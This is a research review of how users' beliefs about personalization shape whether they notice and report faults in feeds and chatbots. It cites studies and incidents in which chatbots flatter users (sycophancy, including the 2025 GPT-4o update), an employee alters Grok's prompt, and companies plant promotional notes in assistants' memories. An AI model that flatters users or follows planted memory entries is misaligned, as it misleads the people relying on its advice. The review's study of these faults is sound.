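# How users' beliefs about personalization affect whether and when they report AI misbehavior

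## What has to happen before a user's report reveals a fault?

Feeds, recommenders and chatbots personalize their output, which means they change it based on what they have stored or inferred about each user. A feed ranks the kind of video a viewer tends to finish higher, and a chatbot may take into account that someone is vegetarian when it suggests a recipe. These systems sometimes develop faults that their developers' tests miss, so developers depend partly on user complaints to find them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after release "a crucial practice" for AI because these systems vary in unpredictable ways. Personalization complicates that monitoring because a user who mistakes a fault for personalization may see nothing to report.

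### One odd reply and its possible causes

Suppose someone has discussed business plans with the same chatbot for months. It used to point out weak spots, but this week it has praised every plan, including one that loses money on each sale. Personalization, an unannounced update, tampering or chance could each cause this change.

Many assistants send the model a short profile of the user along with the question, and a profile alone can make the model more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placed a one-paragraph description of an invented user directly before a message written to draw agreement for that kind of person, and counted how often the reply went along with a claim that called for correction. The rate rose in all 14 models,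 by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Tests with invented users can't measure how often this happens in daily life. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closer to everyday use by drawing memory profiles from two weeks of real chats by 38 US college students. Overly agreeable advice rose by 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33% with Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

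A silent update is a change to a deployed system that its developer does not tell users about. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Someone who encountered the flattery the weekend before had little reason to connect it with an update.

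Someone might also have tampered with the chatbot by secretly changing its instructions, or the praise might be due to chance. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next and the software draws from them, so any one reply is only a sample from a distribution, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), put the same questions twice to the same version of a model and found that its answers disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Chance is a more plausible explanation for a single gushing reply than for a week of them.

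Comparing replies with a friend is of limited help in spotting a fault, because replies vary widely even between accounts that are working properly. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical questions into their own accounts. When asked to suggest companies, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time without any user history, but 35% of the time in the users' accounts. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the consumer apps and the bare models, but either way, it is normal for a user to get an answer unlike everyone else's.

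To tell the causes apart, a user would need comparisons that few people make. Asking the same question many times would show how much the replies vary by chance; *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses 20 or 30 repeats for each prompt. Using an account with no history would remove most of the personalization, and saved replies from last month would help show a change over time. Even then, a secret alteration can look exactly like a routine update to the user, and only the developer's records can distinguish them.

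### How a system adapts to one user

Feeds and recommenders work mainly from behavior. They collect clicks, likes, shares, comments and responses to advertisements, infer interests from these, and rank new items accordingly. Chatbots add a different method, which runs on text. Before the model produces a reply, the product assembles a prompt that can hold far more than the user's latest message:

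- stored memory, meaning notes about the user that the product keeps between conversations;
- custom instructions, such as a standing request for formal replies;
- the text of the current conversation, as far back as the model's limit on input allows.

Users write their own custom instructions and can see the conversation, but memory is less visible. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. ChatGPT had created the rest unprompted. Users can review and delete entries, but they may not think to look for ones they never requested.

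Lin points out that a model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. These are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds to a given prompt. When a chatbot seems to have got to know someone, it is normally drawing on text that the product adds to the prompt. Developers may later train a new version on stored conversations, but they release that version to many people.

The difference matters when explaining an odd reply, because a change caused by one user's stored memory affects only that user's account, whereas a change in the weights, or in the developer's general instructions to the model, affects many accounts at once. Few users reason this way. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found in interviews that users' ideas of chatbot memory vary widely and often rest on inaccurate analogies.

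### Drift, bias and tampering

Drift is an unintended change in a system's behavior over time, whether sudden or gradual. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a common cause, in which the provider updates the weights, safety policies or serving equipment but keeps the same address for customers' software to call. Customers then get a different product under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance between its harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had flipped by the second test. The GPT-4o episode was also drift, since OpenAI was trying to improve the model and unintentionally made it flatter users.

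Bias is a consistent tilt in output toward some view, group or product. A system can be biased from its first day, in which case its users have no earlier behavior to compare it with.

Tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to a system's instructions, data or weights that alters what users receive. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. A cofounder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change to the prompt (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up South African racial politics, and xAI again blamed an unauthorized change by an employee (The Star, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus ... was 'unauthorised'*). Outsiders can tamper too. Microsoft (2026) found companies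 trying to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories, which an assistant then treats as the user's own preferences. A user who blamed personalization for the resulting recommendations would be only partly right, because the preferences came from a company.

### Five steps from fault to correction

There are five steps between the start of a fault and its correction, and a case from spring 2026 illustrates them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes, as described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

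1. **Exposure.** A user receives output that the fault has affected. One of the Claude Code bugs struck only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, so people who never paused that long did not meet it.
2. **Noticing.** The user registers that the output is odd, before explaining why. In the affected sessions Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
3. **Attribution.** The user assigns a cause. Kris Kang, a head of product at the software company JetBrains, told the trade publication LeadDev that developers who hear nothing about changes must guess whether to blame their code, their prompt, the model or their other tools.
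4. **Reporting.** The user tells the developer, or complains somewhere the developer will see it.
5. **Recognition.** The developer accepts that there is a fault, and can start to correct it.

Self-attribution means that a user blames a problem on their own code, prompt or past behavior. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) asserts that users did this, but it quotes no user who says so, and the users it does quote blamed Anthropic. A report can be useful even if the user's explanation of the cause is wrong or incomplete, as with "Something is off since Tuesday." An explanation stops a report at this step when it makes the odd behavior seem normal or the user's own doing.

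This sequence includes two delays. The reporting delay lasts from the start of the fault until users first report it. The recognition delay lasts from those first reports until the developer accepts that there is a fault. The two are easy to mistake for a single delay because news coverage tends to give only the total.

In the Claude Code case they differed greatly. On March 4 Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default before it answers. (LeadDev calls the changes silent, but Anthropic had explained this one in a message inside the product.) Users began to complain soon afterwards, and the company was investigating by early March. It restored the higher setting on April 7. The two other faults began on March 26 and April 16, and Anthropic had fixed everything by April 20. For the March 4 change, the reporting delay was short, and most of the time before the fix passed after users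 had complained. Anthropic says that the reports were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Every popular product receives some complaints even when nothing has changed, and reports of a real fault have to be distinguishable from these baseline complaints.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The claim about personalization concerns the attribution step. When users notice an odd output caused by a fault, the claim is that those who believe the system adapts to them will more often attribute it to personalization, and so will report it less often, or later, than similar users without that belief.

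A user's belief about personalization affects reporting only if it changes how they explain the AI's behavior and that explanation changes what they do. There is some basis for the first step. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of people using ChatGPT for software work, 17 of 20 participants already knew about its personalization, and participants generally liked it when it saved them effort. The second step is less certain, because someone who thinks a chatbot has profiled them wrongly might complain more. Personalization can also be the fault itself, as it was in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A user who correctly attributes flattery to a stored profile may still be wrong to think it isn't worth reporting.

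Four rival explanations would also produce few or late corrections, without any help from beliefs about personalization.

Users may not notice a fault. Microsoft warns of this with planted memories, since people tend to accept confident recommendations at face value. Users may also notice the behavior and like it. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the flattering version, while some of the company's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. Others suspect a fault but do not report it, because reporting takes time and mostly benefits other people. Finally, users may report a fault promptly and not be believed. Fortune (2026) described Claude Code customers who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and some had cancelled their subscriptions.

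Several of these can operate at once, in different people or in the same person on different days. They do predict different observations, however.

| Explanation | Step that fails | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Users believe the system adapts to them | Attribution | Users can describe the oddness and put it down to their own history; they report more once they learn that the system does not adapt |
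| Users do not notice | Noticing | Users cannot describe any change even when asked; they report once somebody points it out |
| Users like the behavior | Reporting | Users describe the change and rate the new output higher |
| Users do not bother | Reporting | Users say they suspect a fault but send nothing; an easier reporting button brings in more reports |
| Developers do not believe users | Recognition | Dated complaints come long before the developer's acceptance |

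Public records can often settle the last row, because complaints and company statements carry dates. For the other rows, researchers need to ask users what they noticed and how they explained it. The cleanest design would be an experiment in which everyone uses the same faulty chatbot and researchers tell a random half of the users that it adapts to them. The researchers would first ask an open question about anything unusual, then ask what caused it, and record throughout who reports the fault and when. If the hypothesis holds, both halves will notice the fault equally often, but the half who expect adaptation will blame personalization more, and that difference will lead to the gap in reporting. A gap in noticing, or a gap in reporting without a gap in explanations, would suggest a different mechanism.

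Such an experiment has to vary the belief separately from the personalization. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants used a chatbot over several sessions, some with personalized replies and some without. Their ratings of its competence rose equally over the sessions whether or not the replies were personalized. Real adaptation can thus make no difference to how people judge a chatbot, and we would learn little from comparing personalized with unpersonalized systems about what users do when they merely believe a system has adapted to them.

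## What do people believe about how these systems adapt to them?

Users can only mistake a fault for personalization if they have some idea that the system personalizes. Researchers call such ideas folk theories, meaning users' informal explanations of how a system works, which guide what they do. For example, a user who thinks "If I stop liking my cousin's photos, Facebook will stop showing them to me" has an explanation for why some photos appear and others don't, and a reason to keep liking them.

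A folk theory can be wrong and still be useful, and people have little reason to question a theory that works well enough. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* describes Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home thermostats. Some people think of a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is close to the truth. Others think it works like a tap, so that turning it further lets more heat flow. In some cases, people with the tap theory use less energy.

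### How researchers draw out folk theories

Few people have had to put such a theory into words, so researchers draw it out by asking about particular incidents in interviews. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter or Instagram about posts that had gone badly or reached an unexpected audience. The interviewer wrote each factor the participant mentioned on a card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chooses what people see. In a second round, the interviewer added cards with factors from earlier research to see whether participants would change their arrangement.

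Other researchers use probes, which are tools that show participants something the product normally hides. Surveys reach more people. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people, then used another sample of 1,547 to group the metaphors. *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020) analyzes answers to open questions from a representative sample of Norwegians. Respondents portrayed algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative.

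Interviews can show that a belief exists and the reasoning behind it, but they are a poor guide to how many people hold it. The participants in the 2018 interviews were all between 19 and 25 and came from one university community. Surveys are better for measuring how common a belief is, though agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire is easier than thinking of it when a feed behaves oddly. Researchers may also create the theories they collect, since a participant who has never wondered how a feed works may invent an explanation when asked.

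### Users who did not know that there was a filter

A decade ago, many Facebook users did not know that an algorithm selected the stories in their feed. For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) recruited 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, of whom 21 studied or worked at the university there. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend had posted a story for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook left anything out. They thought that if they missed a story, they had scrolled past it too quickly or had not visited often enough.

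The researchers then showed participants FeedVis, a tool that displayed everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week beside the posts Facebook had shown them. Eleven of the unaware users found they had been wrong about friends who never appeared in their feeds. Seven had assumed these friends did not post. A few thought the friends had left Facebook, and one thought a woman with family troubles had closed her account. Some had concluded that a friend was deliberately keeping stories from them because they were not close.

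These users didn't know that software had selected what they saw, so they blamed themselves or their friends. People who blame personalization make a different error, because they know that software selected the output and think it did so for reasons to do with them. Neither group has an obvious reason to contact the developer, so we can't infer from a low number of reports which error users are making. Even people who blame themselves don't necessarily believe in personalization. Someone who says "I scroll too fast" is blaming themselves without supposing that the feed has adapted to their scrolling.

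The 15 participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feed had not been on the site noticeably longer than the others, and did not have noticeably more friends. Most had worked it out by comparison, for example by seeing far more of some friends than of others. Seven reasoned that there was too much material to show it all, and only three mentioned learning about the filter from other people or the news. The aware participants visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the unaware. All 15 had adjusted the feed's settings, which may have taught them about the filter, or they may have adjusted the settings because they already knew.

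After initial surprise, and in some cases anger, many participants accepted the filter. When the researchers let them rearrange a selection of stories, participants moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden", although they wanted 43% of their friends in a different category. The researchers wrote to everyone two to six months later. Of the 30 who replied, 21 had begun trying to steer what they saw, mostly by changing how the feed was sorted or by being more deliberate about likes and visits to friends' pages. Learning about the algorithm corrected participants' mistake about their friends, but it also led many of them to believe that their own clicks shaped the feed.

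### Ten theories of one feed

A later paper from the same project, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, describes ten theories that came up in the interviews. The table is based on Quartz's account of them. Its last column is an inference about where someone who holds each theory would look for the cause of a change.

| Theory | What the user believes | Where a change would seem to come from |
|---|---|---|
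| Personal engagement | Interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts | The user's own clicks |
| Control panel | Hiding items and using settings shapes the feed | The user's own settings |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and perceives what the user is like | The user's own views and character |
| Narcissus | People see more of friends who resemble them | What the user has in common with a friend |
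| Fresh blood | New friends get extra prominence | A friendship the user has just made |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people | The reactions of other users |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than photos or video | The kind of post |
| Original content | A person's own photos travel further than reshared ones | The kind of post |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly can crowd out the rest | Friends' posting habits |
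| Randomness | Facebook picks some posts by chance | Luck |

Half of these theories trace the feed to something about the user, while the others allow for a feed that changes without the user having done anything. When the researchers asked participants how they would gain control over their feeds, participants drew on only two theories, personal engagement and control panel, both of which concern the user's own actions. This is partly a result of the question, since nobody can make a plan that relies on luck, but it does suggest that people practice with the theories that treat their own actions as the cause. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change their feeds. One woman, who wanted to see a story by her cousin, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

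The researchers also found that people quickly came up with theories once an interface had what they call "seams", meaning visible hints about what the automation is doing. FeedVis provided such hints by showing people which posts were missing. But the theories people formed could still be wrong, because several of the ten could explain the same pattern of missing posts.

Researchers in Germany studied similar beliefs among more people than the few dozen in Illinois. After interviewing 30 internet users, they described five theories: economic orientation, personal interaction, popularity, categorization and algorithmic thinking. They turned the interviewees' comments into 19 statements and put them to 331 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. The survey supported every theory except algorithmic thinking, which the researchers thought had failed because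 it rests on inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do. The belief that personal interaction shapes output is therefore not confined to Facebook users or to Americans. The survey also found beliefs about popularity and commercial motives, which do not depend on the individual user.

### How theories form, and why they outlast a change

Most people base their theories on what they see on the platform. In the 2018 interviews, 89% of participants drew on their own observations, and half combined these with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. One participant described a brother whose Instagram recommendations consisted of cat pictures, which he liked, and professional wrestling, which he could not explain. The participant guessed that the brother had once liked a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. The guess may well be right, but it shows how easily people can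 attribute an output that makes no sense to a user's past activity, because almost everyone has clicked on something they no longer remember.

Some people revise their theories more readily than others. DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 participants to have malleable theories and 8 to have rigid ones, and could not classify the remaining 3. One participant with a malleable theory estimated understanding 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, and tripled the number of factors in their model when the interviewer offered new cards. A participant with a rigid theory rejected every new card and repeatedly said they trusted their own observations. People with rigid theories had mostly built them alone, from their own use of the platform. If the platform malfunctioned, they would be poorly placed to learn that other people had seen the same problem.

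A theory that was right last month can become wrong when the platform changes. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users through seven weeks of written tasks in the summer of 2019, and then interviewed each of them. DeVito chose this group because misjudging who will see a post can have serious consequences for them, which gives them reason to watch platforms closely. They are therefore likely to be more alert than the average user. All 25 knew that algorithms were at work, in contrast to the Facebook users of a few years earlier, though their understanding fell into four levels:

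- **Basic awareness.** The user knows that a system is doing something, but not what. One participant called it "internet magic".
- **Causal powers.** The user credits the system with a definite effect, such as choosing which posts a friend sees.
- **Mechanistic fragments.** The user has a list of factors that seem to count, such as comments or type of content, and keeps reshuffling it.
- **Mechanistic ordering.** The user also has a view of how the factors fit together, often in the form of if-then rules.

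Platforms give users few cues that an algorithm has changed. These changes are often small and unexpected, may not affect what a given user does, and happen inside a system that is hard to explain even when it stays the same. Changes to features or the interface, such as a redesigned menu, are much easier to see. Every participant in DeVito's study described at least one change of this kind, and all but three described some change to an algorithm. But when DeVito asked specifically for algorithmic changes, slightly under half of the changes people listed were actually changes to features. Only about a third of the algorithmic changes came from participants who explicitly recognized an algorithm as the source. DeVito counted any change that users perceived, whether or not it had happened, so these figures do not measure how many real changes users missed.

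Participants at the two simpler levels tended to notice algorithmic change through the content itself, especially when it seemed more personalized. They took a more personal feed as a sign that the platform had changed, which is almost the reverse of the hypothesis that believing in personalization hides the change. Another participant considered both a platform change and personalization. Seeing fewer reactions to their posts than five years earlier, they wrote that the "algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much". They added that pages they followed faded from view if they did not react to them, as if Facebook assumed that they wanted to see less.

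When a change fitted people's idea of what the platform was for, they generally tried to adapt, although many regarded this as unpaid work; one participant spent an hour at most on each change. When it did not fit, most used the platform less or left. A few fought back by gaming the algorithm, and one recruited nine friends to test whether different reactions, such as "love" or "anger", affected how far a post spread. People can do all of this without telling the developer. These responses also suggest that people who recognize a platform-wide change, which is the helpful attribution under the hypothesis, may still accept it or close their accounts without reporting anything.

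### What users think a chatbot remembers

Users' theories about chatbots differ from their theories about feeds because chatbots work with conversations. A feed user may wonder which clicks count, while a chatbot user may wonder whether the system remembers last week's discussion and where it keeps it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most of them university-educated, about memory in systems such as ChatGPT. Their answers fell into four groups.

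A substantial group believed that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. Users with this belief start a new chat when the model gets stuck on a flawed instruction, expecting it to forget the instruction. If they then saw the same odd behavior in the new chat, they would have no reason to blame the old one, and might instead suspect the model itself or the way they had phrased the question.

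Others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data. One participant wondered whether the company relabeled past chats and fed them back into training. This belief worried people because it implied that other users might one day receive their private information. It also implies that an odd reply could result from what strangers have typed, since everyone's conversations would alter one shared model and the user's own history would be only a tiny part of the cause.

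A third group, often people with some technical background, described a system that processes what users tell it. In the most elaborate version, the chatbot analyzes the conversation, extracts the points worth remembering and stores them separately. This is close to how products with stored memory work. This belief also makes it easiest for users to attribute an odd reply to personalization, because they can always suppose that the system extracted the wrong point or detected something they had missed.

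Finally, many participants said they did not know. One was unsure whether a memory function existed, and an AI researcher in the sample had never used it. The interviewees mentioned using ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4o, and people's ideas may have changed since then as memory features have become more familiar. Most of the software workers in *Biased or Personalized?* already knew that ChatGPT personalized its answers, but a user can know this without knowing which parts of an answer personalization has affected.

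Lin lists memory among six common misconceptions about language models and describes two opposite errors. At one extreme, people think of a chatbot as an ever-growing diary that learns from their conversations and knows their secrets. At the other, they think it handles every message in isolation and that any continuity is a trick of the interface. Both overlook the difference between the model's fixed weights and the text that a product adds to the prompt. Lin's analysis is conceptual and does not measure how many people make either error. When a chatbot starts to behave strangely, a gradual shift in tone can look like growing familiarity to someone who imagines a diary, while someone who imagines a system without memory has to look for another cause.

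### When people can predict an algorithm

Folk theories would interfere less with spotting faults if people could test them and discard the bad ones. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, January 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how well people can do this under favorable conditions. The researchers assigned 1,250 people in the United States to one of 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 to each. Participants studied a feed of political posts that the algorithm had ranked, without any explanation of how it worked. They then predicted which post in each of several new pairs the algorithm would rank higher. They were told whether each answer was right during a practice round, but not during the test round. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

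The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions:

- **Available.** The idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. Likes do, whereas the number of commas does not.
- **Compact.** The ranking follows a single idea, or several that people naturally treat as one.
- **Aligned.** The person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Random noise in the ranking breaks this condition.

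Technical complexity was not expected to affect how well participants could predict an algorithm, and one of the algorithms that met all three conditions used GPT-4o to rate writing quality. The results supported this expectation. Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one. The two groups of algorithms did not overlap, with average accuracy of 79.6% for the hardest algorithm that met the conditions and 61.6% for the easiest that did not.

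Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. When the ranking did not use likes, replies, views or reposts, 44% still believed that it did. These counts appear on every post, so they are natural to suspect. Some participants scored well with wrong theories, which gave them no reason to abandon those theories. One put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87% of the time, though the algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views.

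Participants did not always drop a wrong theory when it failed, either. More than 50 reported adding factors to their theory after practice questions proved it wrong. One started with the time of posting, then added engagement, and then thought that political content might count too. People seldom said how the factors combined. Such a theory is hard to use for prediction and just as hard to disprove, because some combination of the factors will fit almost any ranking. These participants were also told whether their answers were correct, whereas ordinary users of a feed or chatbot get no such feedback on their explanations of its output.

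The experiment did not include personalized algorithms or algorithms that changed partway through, the cases that matter most for the hypothesis. Since the posts came from other people's feeds, participants had little reason to explain the ranking by their own past behavior. Popowski and colleagues suspect that personalized recommendations may do well on two of their conditions, because "it picks what I like" is a familiar idea that people can apply themselves. If so, users might predict a personalized feed quite well while it works properly. They might then readily notice a recommendation they hate but miss a fault that gives them slightly too much of what they enjoy.

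### Which beliefs make odd output look personal

Of the beliefs that researchers have found, those that connect output to the user's own record are the most likely to make users mistake a fault for personalization. For feeds, these are the personal engagement and control panel theories. For chatbots, they are the beliefs that the model learns from one's chats and that it selects things to remember. Each belief gives users an explanation that is specific to them and hard to check. For example, someone whose feed suddenly fills with miracle diets can probably remember watching a recipe video that seems to explain it.

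The Eye of Providence theory goes further because it does not depend on a particular click. One participant in the Facebook study took his friends' "very liberal posts" as a sign that Facebook could perceive his own political leanings. If the feed had instead acquired a political bias that affected everyone, a user who shared its politics would see the same posts and could draw the same conclusion. Users with opposing views would find it harder to believe that the feed was matching their own politics, and might be the first to object.

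Users should be more likely to report misbehavior when they attribute it to something that many users share. Under the popularity theory, strange posts rise because other people like them. Under the economic orientation theory, the platform serves its own commercial interests, so an odd recommendation looks like the company's doing. Users who think that a chatbot forgets everything between conversations have no stored history to blame. Users with these beliefs may still not report what they see. Someone who thinks that companies always manipulate their feeds may find one more instance unremarkable, and someone who attributes odd replies to chance may just wait for the next one.

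How precise a belief is may matter as much as what it is about. The belief "it adapts to me" is compatible with nearly any output. "It shows me more of the friends whose posts I like" is a prediction that can fail, for instance if a close friend's posts disappear even though the user likes them every day. Users with the more detailed belief are just as convinced that the system is personalized, but they are more likely to notice when it does something personalization can't explain. A survey that only measures whether people think an algorithm adapts to them would put both kinds of user in the same group.

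Predicting a person's reaction from any single belief is also risky, because people commonly hold several. Popowski and colleagues suggest that users keep multiple theories because they are uncertain, and choose among them afterwards to explain what happened. Such a user might attribute a welcome change to their own good taste and an unwelcome one to the company.

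## Can people tell whether a system has really adapted to them?

Users' theories about personalization can do harm because people cannot always tell whether a system has really adapted to them. They can overlook real adaptation or perceive adaptation that has not happened. A user who blames personalization for a fault that affects everyone is making the second mistake, and would look for another cause if they could see that the odd reply had nothing to do with their own history. Researchers can test for this mistake by telling people that a system adapts to them when it does not. To test for overlooked adaptation, they have people use personalized and ordinary systems without saying which is which.

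### Five days of advice, with and without personalization

In the Google DeepMind trial that *Tailored to you* describes, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included personal boundaries and how they showed affection. All of them had first answered a long survey about their lives, values and hobbies. The researchers then randomly gave each person one of three versions:

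- **Control.** The chatbot kept nothing from one session to the next.
- **Memory.** The chatbot's prompt included a summary of that person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey.** The prompt included a description of the person, which another model had written from their survey answers.

The researchers did not reveal who had which version until the end. Everyone had supplied the same kind of personal information, so people in the control group could easily have believed their chatbot was using it.

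Like their ratings of the chatbot's competence, participants' ratings of its usefulness and their sense of closeness to it rose at a similar rate in all three groups. A user who feels that a chatbot is getting better at helping them may just be getting used to it.

Participants did perceive the personalization when the researchers asked about it directly. After the last session, they rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that the responses felt personalized, that the chatbot seemed to have information about their preferences, that it seemed to know them well, and that its responses were generic. On the four ratings combined, the memory group rated its chatbot 0.80 points more personalized than the control group did, and the survey group 0.94 points more. Dividing these differences by the spread of the ratings gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.67 and 0.79, where 0.5 is conventionally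 considered medium and 0.8 large.

Even with effects of this size, the groups' ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from either personalized group would give a higher rating than a random person from the control group about 70% of the time. With no difference between the groups, this would be 50%. Many people with a personalized chatbot must therefore have rated it as less personal than some people rated the control version.

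The trial also made adaptation easier to notice than it often is. Participants talked about their own lives, and the personalized models' prompts included guidance on tailoring replies. A feed that moves a few posts up or down gives users no such cues. Participants also rated five days of conversation, whereas a user who gets an odd reply has to judge what caused that one reply.

One result suggests that people also respond to the way a chatbot personalizes. After the first session, the memory group was less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice (d = 0.35). The model had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, only its instructions on how to personalize. The researchers think those instructions may explain the difference.

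### Judging a single message

People find it harder to recognize personalization in a single message. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed ten beauty advertisements to 284 women in the UK. Five were designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts. The women judged whether each ad targeted their own personality type. Those who had first filled in an unrelated questionnaire scored 64%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who had instead completed a questionnaire about extraversion and seen their own result scored 90%.

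In a second experiment, completing the extraversion questionnaire helped even without feedback, but reading a description of extraversion alone did not. People had to think about how extraverted they were themselves, not just know what kind of trait the advertiser was targeting. Even the 64% probably overstates how well people do in daily life, because the instructions had told them that the ads targeted different personalities, and most users of a feed or chatbot get no such warning.

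*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) studied messages that a language model had tailored to the recipient's personality. People's ratings of a message had no detectable association with whether it was tailored in this way. People who received more of the tailored messages overall perceived more personalization, though the study could not rule out that they were more receptive to begin with. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), a program that adapted its activities to what users wrote scored 3.39 for perceived personalization, and the control program scored 3.40. The paper suggests that participants may not have distinguished between content that fitted them and an activity whose structure felt personal.

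People can like a reply that nobody tailored to them, so a user who judges by how well a reply suits them may wrongly conclude that the system has adapted. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. The researchers trained one model on each person's own ratings and another on the pooled ratings of everyone in the original study. Participants talked to these and two other models without knowing which was which. They preferred both newly trained models to a generic one, but training on a person's own ratings brought only a marginal gain over training on everybody's. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a personalized reply to an ordinary one in 62% of blind comparisons, even though the researchers had tailored the personalized replies to invented users.

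Training on people's ratings also made the models in *PRISM-X* more sycophantic. Someone who feels a chatbot understands them unusually well may therefore be getting flattery it gives everyone.

Personalization can change what people decide without much changing how they see the system. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that used details of participants' circumstances changed their decisions. Of eight measures of how they perceived the AI, only their sense that it had influenced them changed significantly, rising from 4.46 to 5.20 (d = 0.41). Users could report feeling influenced, but they could not tell from that feeling alone what had caused it.

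### Sham personalization

People readily believe in personalization that does not exist. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), researchers told participants that an app would recommend activities to suit their personalities. The app picked activities at random, but participants believed the recommendations were based on their personality traits.

Several experiments have used games and puzzles. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) told people playing the survival game *Don't Starve* that it contained an adaptive AI. According to Vice, the researchers said the AI could design the map to suit each player's skill. The game had no such feature, but these players reported feeling more immersed. The study involved only 21 players.

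*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments in which 369 and 100 participants solved word puzzles of equal difficulty without help from an AI. Those who believed an adaptive AI was supporting them expected to do better. They still had higher expectations after finishing the puzzles, so working without support had not corrected the belief.

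A false claim about a personal match can also affect how people use a real product. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores. As Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, people who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as people who saw a low one.

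People sometimes rate real personalization higher than false personalization. In *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014), researchers presented recommended Facebook privacy settings to all users as personalized, but gave some users the most popular settings instead. Of these users, 73% considered the settings appropriate for them and 16% inappropriate. The truly personalized settings still did better on all four of the study's measures. For example, 59% of users said they were likely to apply them, compared with 47% for the popular ones.

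People also react badly when a message seems meant for somebody else. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with personalized ones and with falsely personalized ones, which did not match the recipient. The falsely personalized appeals consistently did worse than the generic ones. The paper's explanation is that a message aimed at the wrong person seems less relevant than one aimed at nobody in particular.

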